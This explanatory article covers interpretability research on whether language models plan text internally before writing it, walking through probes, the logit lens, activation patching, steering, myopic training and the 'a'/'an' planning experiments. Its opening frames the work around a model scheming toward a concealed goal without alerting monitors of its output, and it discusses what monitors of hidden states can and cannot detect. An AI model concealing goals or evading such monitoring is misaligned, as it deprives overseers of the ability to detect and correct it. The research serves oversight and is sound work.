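# Can Planning Be Seen Inside a Language Model Before It Emits a Token?

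## What happens inside a model before a token appears

A large language model continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token appears, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. If a model prepares a word that it will write only later, or weighs one answer against another, the evidence should be in those numbers, and someone who reads only the finished text would not find it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that unwritten planning could let a model scheme (work towards a goal it conceals) without alerting whoever monitors its output.

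It is hard to tell whether the recordings show planning, because much depends on the tool that made them and on what counts as a plan. Understanding either issue requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From input to output

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first looks up a vector for each token in a table it learned in training. If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Texas" gives it four vectors. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes how the model combines each vector, called the token's *embedding*, with information about the token's place in the sequence to form the first *hidden state* at that position. Models vary in size; the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers at each position.

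Each layer then changes the hidden state twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the two steps as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and some rescaling left out:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first line is attention, which carries information from one position to another. The layer computes a *query* for each position, and a *key* and a *value* for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the layer adds to the hidden state. This lets the earlier word "capital" affect the hidden state at "Texas". The second line is the feed-forward step (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It expands the hidden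 state into a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and compresses the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information while the feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts, so the link from Texas to Austin plausibly comes from the feed-forward step.

Both steps add to the hidden state rather than replace it. After layer 20, the hidden state is the embedding plus everything the first twenty layers have added, and a contribution from layer 5 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector also has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can take it from a middle layer and feed it to a tool built for the final one.

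At the top, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), where $L$ is the last layer and LN a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

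$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The hidden state is a sum, so each logit is also a sum if we ignore normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) breaks each logit down into the contributions of individual attention and feed-forward components.

All this makes up one *forward pass*. A separate step then picks the token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The random draw happens outside the network, which limits how well the token can be predicted from the hidden states. If a model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, nobody can tell from its hidden states which one will appear. Once the program has picked "is", it appends the word to the input, and the next pass starts.

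### Depth and position

Processing a text produces a grid of hidden states, with one state for each layer at each token. *Depth* is the order of layers within a pass, and *position* is the order of tokens across passes. A representation can appear late in one order and early in the other. For example, "Austin" can become readable late in depth, only in the upper layers, but early in position, at the word "Texas".

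Attention connects the token positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that in each layer, the attention heads (units that work in parallel) read the states that the previous layer left at the current position and all preceding ones. Information doesn't flow from later positions to earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives this as the reason to look at the last position for any computation that depends on the full input.

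Information also doesn't flow from higher layers to lower ones. The model can use what layer 20 adds at "Texas" when it processes "is", but only from layer 21 onwards. No later position can read what the last layer adds, so that layer can affect the rest of the text only through the token that the program picks. For a plan to remain available after its forward pass, it has to be present before the last layer. Otherwise, the model has to work it out again from the text.

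An ordinary transformer cannot pause before a hard word, because it runs the same number of layers to produce "is" as to produce the answer to a difficult sum. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts this fixed amount of computation with human speech. The model computes nothing between passes, so if a busy server takes two seconds over a token, the extra wait adds no computation. "Before" can therefore mean a lower layer or an earlier position. Within one pass, a build-up has only as many steps as there are layers, except in some newer designs that run the same layers several times.

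Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this argument also applies to hidden planning. They reply that simpler, heuristic planning is still possible, much as people with modest planning ability still prepare their sentences ahead. One could also object that the argument counts only the computation at a single token position. Later positions can use states computed at earlier ones, so the computation behind one answer may be spread over many passes.

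*Sub-token monitoring* means reading hidden states at points within the forward pass, before the program samples the next token. The prefix refers to how finely the monitor measures the computation, not to word fragments, which the literature calls subword tokens. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a monitor that recorded the state after every layer would collect 131,072 numbers for each token.

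### What the instruments can show

People can't interpret a model's raw hidden states directly. Some methods translate these states into a readable form without changing the model's computation, while others alter a state and compare the model's output with and without the change. Altering states gives stronger evidence about planning, though it also has weaknesses.

A *probe* is a small classifier. A researcher collects hidden states from many runs, labels each with some property, and trains the classifier to predict the label, usually with a linear formula, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, in which $g$ converts the result into a prediction. Success on new examples shows that the hidden state carries information about the property, but not that the model uses it, since hidden states can contain information that no later layer uses. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property itself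 from other information in the hidden state. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues want such baselines to be standard practice, and regard probing as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, as though the remaining layers did not exist. In the version of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, the scores at layer $\ell$ are

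$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}(h^{(\ell)}) + b_U$$

where $b_U$ is a bias term that some models lack. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The right continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. A high score shows that the state already favours a token in the terms that the output layer works with. A low score shows rather little, because middle layers may hold the same information in a different format. The *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer, but it does so by imitating the model's final output, and may for that reason hide the steps in between. A variant from 2026, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how strongly a hidden state tends to promote each token in the outputs from that position on. All three are ways of reading, and a reading alone leaves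 the causal role of the decoded token untested.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, which replaces a component's output on a clean prompt with its output on a counterfactual one. If the model's answer moves towards the one that fits the counterfactual prompt, the inserted state contains information that the model uses. The swap doesn't show where else that information is stored. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have another route to the same output.

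Hanna and Ameisen report a case in which probing and patching gave conflicting results. They gave models the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They trained probes on the hidden states at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first; several other models stayed below 0.5. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the states at that token, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than one case in ten. The probes had therefore found something that predicted the animal but did not determine it. This falls somewhat short of proving that no plan existed, since later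 positions could still use the rest of the first prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that several representations might jointly determine the animal.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by taking the average hidden state over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over another. Maar and colleagues add such a vector at a single token, for instance at the end of a line of verse, and look for effects several tokens later. They reason that if the position held no representation of the later word, intervening there would not change that word in a predictable way. This doesn't quite follow, because a strong intervention may introduce a goal that the unmodified model never had, and later layers may still respond to it. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering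 as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the behaviour, since an added vector can disturb several features at once or produce the result by an unintended path. Removing a representation that was already active comes closer to showing what the model does without intervention.

Many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers try to find better units, called *sparse features*. A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network trained to imitate one feed-forward block. It converts the block's input into a very long list of features, most of them zero on any given input, and reconstructs the block's output from the nonzero ones. Hanna and Ameisen worked with transcoders for Qwen-3, a family of open models, that have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, and they can switch it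 off or amplify it. They can also calculate how much each feature directly raises the next and draw the chain of influence in one particular run as a *feature circuit*. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the circuit as an unexplained error term, so a feature that seems to be missing may be one the transcoder failed to capture.

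### Planning, deliberation and commitment

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that token somewhere beyond the very next position, which they call *forward planning*. It must also cause the model to write a context that suits the token, which they call *backward planning* because the model works back from the goal to the words that lead there. Being able to predict a later token from the hidden states is not enough. For example, when a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future tokens are easy to predict even though it has nothing to plan.

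The sentence about Texas is their own example. At "Texas", a model may already hold a representation of "Austin", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. The backward condition holds only if the representation also causes the model to write "is", the token in between. It very likely does not, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. By this standard, the model has retrieved a fact early but has not planned. The choice between "a" and "an" is a fairer test, because the article depends on the noun that follows.

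Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of later tokens. They require a causal effect only for what they call *successful* planning, in which the intermediate tokens must also make the goal more likely. A model could therefore plan forward by their definition and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's test. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition is more useful for judging whether a monitor has detected a plan, because it specifies an effect that an experiment can look for.

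*Deliberation* is the weighing of alternatives. To establish it, one would want to show that hidden states represent at least two candidates, that the balance between them shifts during the computation, and that this balance affects the outcome. A model might deliberate without planning if it compares four answer letters and the letter is the next token, or plan without deliberating if one rhyme word comes up at once without a rival. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the corresponding properties, which it calls horizon (how far ahead the computation reaches) and branch awareness (whether it represents alternative continuations). The horizon depended on the task. In text from a formal grammar, the computation before an output was tied mainly to the next few tokens, whereas in a path-finding task it carried a relatively large amount of information about later tokens.

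*Commitment* is the point after which the model's preference for one answer no longer changes, by a stated measure. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal track the logit-lens ranking of the answer letters and place commitment at the layer where the eventual winner climbs most steeply on average. Another measure could place it elsewhere in the same run. Commitment doesn't imply that the model weighed anything, because a fact that it merely looks up also has a first layer at which it becomes readable.

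### What would a build-up look like?

A *build-up* is a signal that grows within a single run before a choice and predicts that choice. Suppose a model has to name a city in Texas and writes "Austin" in some runs and "Houston" in others. At the position just before the name, a build-up would appear as some measure of "Austin" that starts low, rises from layer to layer, and rises further in the runs that end in Austin. These runs would have to differ in their prompts or in the text already written, because identical input produces identical hidden states, and the outcomes then differ only through random sampling.

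Several other processes would produce much the same curve. One is *background activation*, activity that is present whether or not the model is making the choice in question. For example, a representation of Texan cities may stay active throughout a passage on Texas and predict "Austin" fairly well without marking any decision. The logit lens can also create a rise, because hidden states come to resemble the output layer's format in later layers. The winning token's score may therefore climb with depth even if the model chose that token much earlier, in another format. Averaging across runs can also turn sudden jumps at different layers into a smooth slope.

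Information about future tokens may be a by-product of predicting the present one. Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a hidden state might help with later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless at the present position but will help later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the present token also happen to serve later ones. Ordinary training permits both, since errors at later positions also adjust the computation at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues blocked that signal, so that the model learned at each position only from its error at that position, and measured how much worse it performed.

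The first experiment used an artificial task that all but forces preparation. Every input is a random number $x$, and the required output is sometimes $x$ itself and sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding inputs. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it until a later position needs it. Probes found that the normally trained two-layer model had stored the sine of the current number after its first layer. When the sum was required in 30% of cases, this model's error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the model trained without the forward-looking signal and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. So transformers can learn to prepare across positions. This falls short of planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because the stored sines don't represent a later token that the model is working towards.

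On natural language, by contrast, models the size of GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, which favours breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that served the immediate prediction. It calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the evidence consists of correlations across features on general text, where the next word seldom depends on a particular later one, and all of these models are small by current standards.

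## Reading later text from a single hidden state

If a model prepares text before writing it, it should be possible to predict some of that text early from the model's hidden states. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this for the next few tokens, and other researchers have since tested it for paragraphs and whole responses. They all found that hidden states predict later text better than chance, but they disagree about whether this amounts to planning.

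### The next few tokens

Pal and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers. One of their examples is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to favour "New", because that token comes next. The researchers tested whether the same state also contains "York", which the model produces only in the following forward pass.

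The first method used linear probes, one for each layer and each distance ahead. Some of these gave a score to every token in the vocabulary. Others estimated the hidden state that the model would have at its top layer $N$ positions later, and passed the estimate to the model's own output layer:

$$\hat{h}^{L}_{T+N} = f_\theta(h^{\ell}_{T})$$

Here $T$ is the current position and $\ell$ is the layer that the probe reads. With $N=1$, a perfect probe would turn the state at "in" into the state that produces "York".

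In the second method, Pal and colleagues transplanted the state at "in" into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replacing that prompt's last state. Nothing in that prompt concerns New York, so if the model goes on to write "New York City", the transplanted state must have supplied the information. Prompts written by hand worked poorly, so the researchers trained a *soft prompt* of ten artificial input vectors for each layer to recover as much of the later text as possible from the transplanted state. They kept the model itself fixed.

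The soft prompt gave the best results. On 1,000 test positions, it identified the second token ahead ("York" in the example) in more than 48% of cases at the best layer. A baseline using only word-pair frequencies identified it in 20.1%. For names several tokens long, accuracy was 44% for the second token ahead, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth, similar to or slightly lower than for other text. Accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where that confidence was above 90%. The second token ahead was easiest to read in the middle layers, and the next token at the top. This makes sense, since no later position can use what the top layer adds.

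Two design choices inflate these figures. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text. The transplant run also receives the tokens in between, so "New" is already in its input when it predicts "York". A language model can often predict "York" from "New" with little other information, and word-pair frequencies underestimate this ability. A tougher baseline would give GPT-J the same intervening tokens with an uninformative hidden state. The linear probes did not receive those tokens, and for most kinds of token they scored between 20% and 30% at layer 14, not far above the word-pair baseline.

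### Whole responses

A few tokens are a short horizon. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of an entire response from the hidden states that the model has when it finishes reading the prompt. They chose six:

- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal that appears in a story
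- the option that the model picks in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question will be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim will match the truth

The main experiments covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four tuned to follow instructions and four untuned. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues stored the hidden states, let the model write its most probable response and labelled that response. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 60% of the examples and kept the rest for validation and testing. The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five answer options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties.

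The probes beat guessing on all four classification tasks, and their estimates of length and step count correlated with the true values. The animal probes of Hanna and Ameisen, described earlier, repeated one of these tests and gave similar scores on Llama-3 8B. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, though less accurately. The probes needed very little capacity, with performance levelling off at about 8 hidden units for the last two properties, 16 for length and step count, and 32 for animals and answer options. Their small size makes it less likely that they computed the answers themselves.

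In a separate run, Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own response length or choice of animal. The untuned models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and the tuned ones did only slightly better. So asking a model what it is about to write can't replace a probe, at least for these properties and models of this size.

The probes may still be reading a property of the prompt. A request for a detailed explanation tends to get a longer response than a yes-or-no question, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe that detects the type of request or the difficulty of the question can predict both outcomes even if the model has prepared nothing. Dong and colleagues guard against a related shortcut. If a model answers in the language of the prompt, a probe could predict "oui" or "yes" just from the language of the first token, so they had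 the model write an explanation before its answer. This keeps the first token from revealing the answer, but the prompt might still reveal it. A useful control would be to predict the same properties from a different model's representation of the prompt.

The signal develops across the layers instead of being present in the input embeddings, which they take as evidence that it is more than a simple correlation. This is weak evidence, because every prompt ends with the same fixed template. The embedding at the last token is therefore identical for every prompt, and anything specific to a prompt has to arrive through attention. We would expect the signal to develop across layers whether the model is planning or only reading.

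Dong and colleagues also followed two of the signals through the response. Probe accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an early outline, then more local writing, then a final phase in which the plan becomes clear again. But they had trained the probes on states from the start of the response, so the dip could mean that the model stores the same information differently later in the response. The recovery could occur because the text written so far has begun to reveal the outcome.

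### Paragraphs and outlines

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of a paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the blank line before it. In one method, they inserted the states into a fresh copy of the model whose only input was a blank line, then had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to the vector that SONAR, a separate text autoencoder, would assign to the upcoming paragraph, then used SONAR to decode the predicted vector into text.

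For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the fresh copy the first few tokens of the real paragraph and had it guess the rest. They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The inserted states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, so both did about as well as a copy given five real tokens, which scored 0.50. A copy given no information about the paragraph scored 0.20, and the original model scored 0.82 when it rewrote the paragraph with the full context.

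The recovered information was mostly about topic. A language model judged that 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details and supporting facts with the original. For the inserted states, the figures were 43% and 15%. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the general subject.

The topic of the next paragraph is often easy to guess from the previous ones. A decoder given only the document's topic would beat a copy given no information about the text, so the comparison with 0.20 overstates the evidence for planning. Pochinkov and colleagues use a fairer test, with pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. In Gemma-2-9B, similarity to the second subject averaged 0.12 just before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after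 it. They conclude that the model is relatively short-sighted and plans each paragraph when it reaches it. The method may exaggerate this, because a copy that continues from a state in the middle of a paragraph will naturally finish that paragraph first, whether or not the state also contains the next subject.

### Decodable is not planned

Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning at the scale of a paragraph if the paragraph's content can be decoded from its activations before the model writes it. This definition would also count the model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 in Hanna and Ameisen's example as planning, along with any model that always writes the same token. The same objection applies to probes that predict a tool call before the model has begun to reason.

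It also applies to much of what *Future Lens* found. At the last word of "Marty McFly from", some of GPT-J's layers yield "Back to the Future". The model has evidently linked the character with the film, but it could have retrieved that fact without planning any particular sentence.

Hanna and Ameisen supported the objection with the swap described earlier, which rarely produced the other prompt's animal. The swap changed the animal in fewer than 30% of cases, even though it replaced the states that the probes had read. Some of the matches with the other prompt's animal may also be accidental, since any disturbance that changes the animal will sometimes produce that one. The swap affected Llama-3 8B, the only model that both teams tested, more than the other models.

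Hanna and Ameisen also argue from the stories themselves. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't prepare for it, and the model could have picked the animal on reaching that word. This is a good reason to doubt backward planning in these stories. It bears less on Dong and colleagues' other five properties, which Hanna and Ameisen did not test with a swap. Dong and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

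### Measuring without a labelled probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe to predict the later text. It compresses large blocks of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, and then measures how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another. The measure is *mutual information*:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

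If the two codes are independent, then $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. The sum grows as particular codes occur together more often than they would by chance.

The researchers trained their own small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3. On text from a formal grammar, the states before the first output held less information about outputs further ahead, and the amount fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. But on path-finding, where the model reads a list of connections and writes a route from a start to a goal, the early states held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first when routes were short. The model may have worked backwards from the goal, though the researchers also point out that the connections leave less doubt about the later stop.

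The path-finding task also tested whether the model represents alternatives. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no stops in common. In the puzzles the model solved, the researchers compared how much information its early states held about the correct route it did not write and about the decoy. On short routes, the states held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On long routes, the ratio was only 1.45. The model solved 92% of the puzzles with short routes and 60% of those with long ones. A version trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 on short routes and 1.82 on long ones.

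This is some evidence that the model represents more than one candidate, which is one part of deliberation. The prompt contains both correct routes and the decoy, so the difference probably reflects which routes reach the goal. The experiment doesn't show that the model compares the two correct routes, or that information about the unused one affects its choice. The researchers use mutual information to compare settings and say it isn't a direct measure of planning.

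### Why hidden states contain later text

None of these experiments explains how information about later text gets into a hidden state. Wu and colleagues used training to study how much of it is pre-caching, which the model does to help predict later tokens, and how much is breadcrumbs, a by-product of predicting the current token. An example of breadcrumbs is a state that favours "New" because the answer is New York. That state already contains what the model needs to predict "York", without the model giving anything up.

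During training, each position $j$ has a loss $\ell_j$, which measures how badly the model predicted the token there. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but one can imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ for each position $i$ and split the adjustment accordingly:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

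The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the current position, while those with $j > i$ make the computation at position $i$ more useful for later tokens. Only the $j > i$ terms encourage pre-caching, and *myopic training* removes them. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer affect how the model learns to compute those states. The *myopia gap* is the loss of the myopic model minus the loss of a normally trained one. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, the gap should be close to zero.

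The artificial task with the ten sines produced a large gap between the normally trained model and the myopic one, even when the task required the sum in only 1% of cases. Each stored sine then had about a 90% chance of never being used ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but the normally trained model's error was still only 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. Learning to prepare therefore reduces error even when the model rarely uses what it has stored.

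For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's smallest architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier states from the normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. Access to earlier positions lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05 (last row). It lowers the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94% as much, even though that model never learned to prepare anything. The myopic model did better than the normal model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

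The gap could be small even if the normal model devotes a lot of its computation to later tokens, because it might lose as much on the present token as it gains afterwards. The third row tests this with a model that takes its earlier states from the normal model and can devote all its own computation to the next token. If the normal model were giving up much accuracy on the present token, the third model should do far better, but it improves the loss by only 0.02. At this size, then, the normal model gives up very little accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones.

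Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They continued training the finished models, either normally or myopically, because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The gap between the two versions grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. Starting from finished models makes this gap harder to interpret. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from their original training, which would shrink the gap, or they may not have had time to adapt to myopic training, which would widen it. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

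### What carries over to current models

Researchers have repeated some parts of this work on newer models more than others. Pal and colleagues used only GPT-J. Dong and colleagues extended their tests of response length and story animals to models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that larger models in a family gave better predictions, though size did not predict scores across families. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal probe on Qwen-3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and the swap on those with up to 14 billion. Wu and colleagues' largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and their method is hard to scale because it requires training each model twice with full access to its parameters.

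Many current models are also trained further with rewards for whole responses, which gives them a more direct incentive to prepare than next-token prediction does. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, response length and step count could be read more clearly from the hidden states of instruction-tuned models than from those of untuned ones. This fits the idea that later training encourages preparation, but tuned models may also just write more regular responses, which are easier to predict.

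A small myopia gap in a current model would not rule out planning either. If a model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a", the representation helps with the next token, so it would be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' framework. But it would also meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning.

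## Choosing "a" or "an" to fit a noun not yet written

A person completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to think of the noun before writing the article. "An" is right only because "accountant" starts with a vowel sound, and a writer with no noun in mind would do better to guess "a". If a language model reliably writes "an" here and "a" when the noun is "biologist", it must already represent the noun, or at least its first sound, in the forward pass that produces the article.

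The choice between "a" and "an" is probably the clearest case of a plan inside a single forward pass. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of Hanna and Ameisen's paper, makes the single pass part of its definition of planning. The planned word comes only one token after the article, so the plan is very short. But grammar determines which article is correct, and it's easy to predict what a model without a plan would write.

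### From the job description to the article

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given only a description, the models often didn't complete it with the intended noun, so the researchers put a completed description before it, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist." In this case, the model can't find the right article, "an", by copying from the completed description, which uses "a".

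They then traced the feature circuit behind the 14B model's answer, "an". The job description activates features for accounting and accountants. These activate features that promote the beginning of the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the logit of "an". The accountant features are active at the word "is", before the model has written anything.

The features for the planned noun appear to represent the word "accountant" in general. Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that they are specific to cases where the model is about to write it.

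### Success depends on size

Besides "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen tested two pairs of words in which the choice depends on what follows. One word in each pair is more common, so they measured *recall* separately for each word. Recall is how often the model predicts a word when that word is the correct choice.

| Pair | Example | Cases | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is → an (accountant) | 458, of which 105 need "an" | Zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, above 0.8 at 14B |
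| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there → is (1) | 360 | Poor below 8B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es → el (pulpo, "octopus") | 411, of which 188 need "la" | Rises with size, never above 0.6 |

Every model did well on the common forms. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and recall of "an" rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the small models know the nouns by supplying the correct article and letting the models continue. Even the small ones usually produced the expected noun. In the counting task, they produced the correct number whether the verb before it was right or wrong, which led to phrases like "there are 1 dog". This shows that the small models can do the sum, but not that they had done it before choosing the verb, since they could have worked out the number one token later.

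The 14B and 32B models behaved differently when given the wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" even if the correct answer was larger, so agreement with the verb evidently affected their output more than the correct sum did. On the article task, the best models still wrote the intended noun after the wrong article in 30% to 40% of cases, and wrote something else in the rest. A model can therefore drop a planned noun when the article before it doesn't fit.

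Spanish was the least successful task. The models had few active features for the planned noun, and those they had responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish. Training after the basic next-token stage made no consistent difference. The untuned models were slightly better at "an", but only the tuned ones reached high recall of "is".

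Ordinary training may do little to encourage this kind of preparation. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it is penalized for that one token, but its next prediction still starts from the correct text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

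### Removing the noun and strengthening it

The circuit suggests that "accountant" causes "an", but the calculation behind it holds some of the model's computation fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen changed the features and reran the model. To find the planning features automatically, they selected features that were active at the last word of the prompt and that either promoted the planned noun (or its beginning) or had that noun in at least five of their ten top-activating texts.

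They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely in the cases that needed "an", and multiplying them made it much more likely. Multiplying also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have much of the 14B model's mechanism even though they fail more often.

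As a control, the researchers picked the same number of features at random from those active at that position. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, as expected, but multiplying them didn't improve the model's answers. The improvement therefore depends on which features the researchers strengthen.

Neither intervention had much effect where the correct article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen explain this by the fact that "a" is far more common in English, so a model needs the noun mainly to overrule its default. A simplified formula shows why the difference could be large:

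$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{an}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{a}) = s - b$$

Here $b$ is the model's general preference for "a" and $s$ is the noun's contribution. As an invented example, suppose that $b=2$, that "accountant" contributes $s=3$ and "biologist" $s=-1$, and that the model considers only the two articles. With "accountant", the probability of "an" is 73%, and removing the noun's contribution lowers it to 12%. With "biologist", the probability of "a" is 95%, and removing the noun's contribution lowers it only to 88%. The noun affects the score in both cases, but removing its contribution changes the article only with "accountant".

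The models had roughly as many active planning features when the noun needed "a" as when it needed "an", so the weak effect on "a" doesn't mean that they hadn't planned a noun. We can't learn much from this experiment about a plan that agrees with the default.

Hanna and Ameisen also used the circuits to calculate what share of the prompt's total influence on the output passed through the planning features. For nouns that need "an", the share was larger when the model chose correctly. But it was never large, probably because most of the circuit establishes that some article should come next.

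### Could something simpler explain it?

The accountant features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the vector they add to the hidden state happens to resemble the output vector for "an". If another part of the model raised the probability of both articles, that small resemblance could be enough to make "an" the more likely of the two. The model would then not need an intermediate step in which the noun activates a feature for the right article.

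To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, so the change could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Hanna and Ameisen also amplified the same features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Resemblance between "accountant" and "an" therefore can't explain the main result. The story experiment also shows that the noun's features produce an article only when the sentence needs one.

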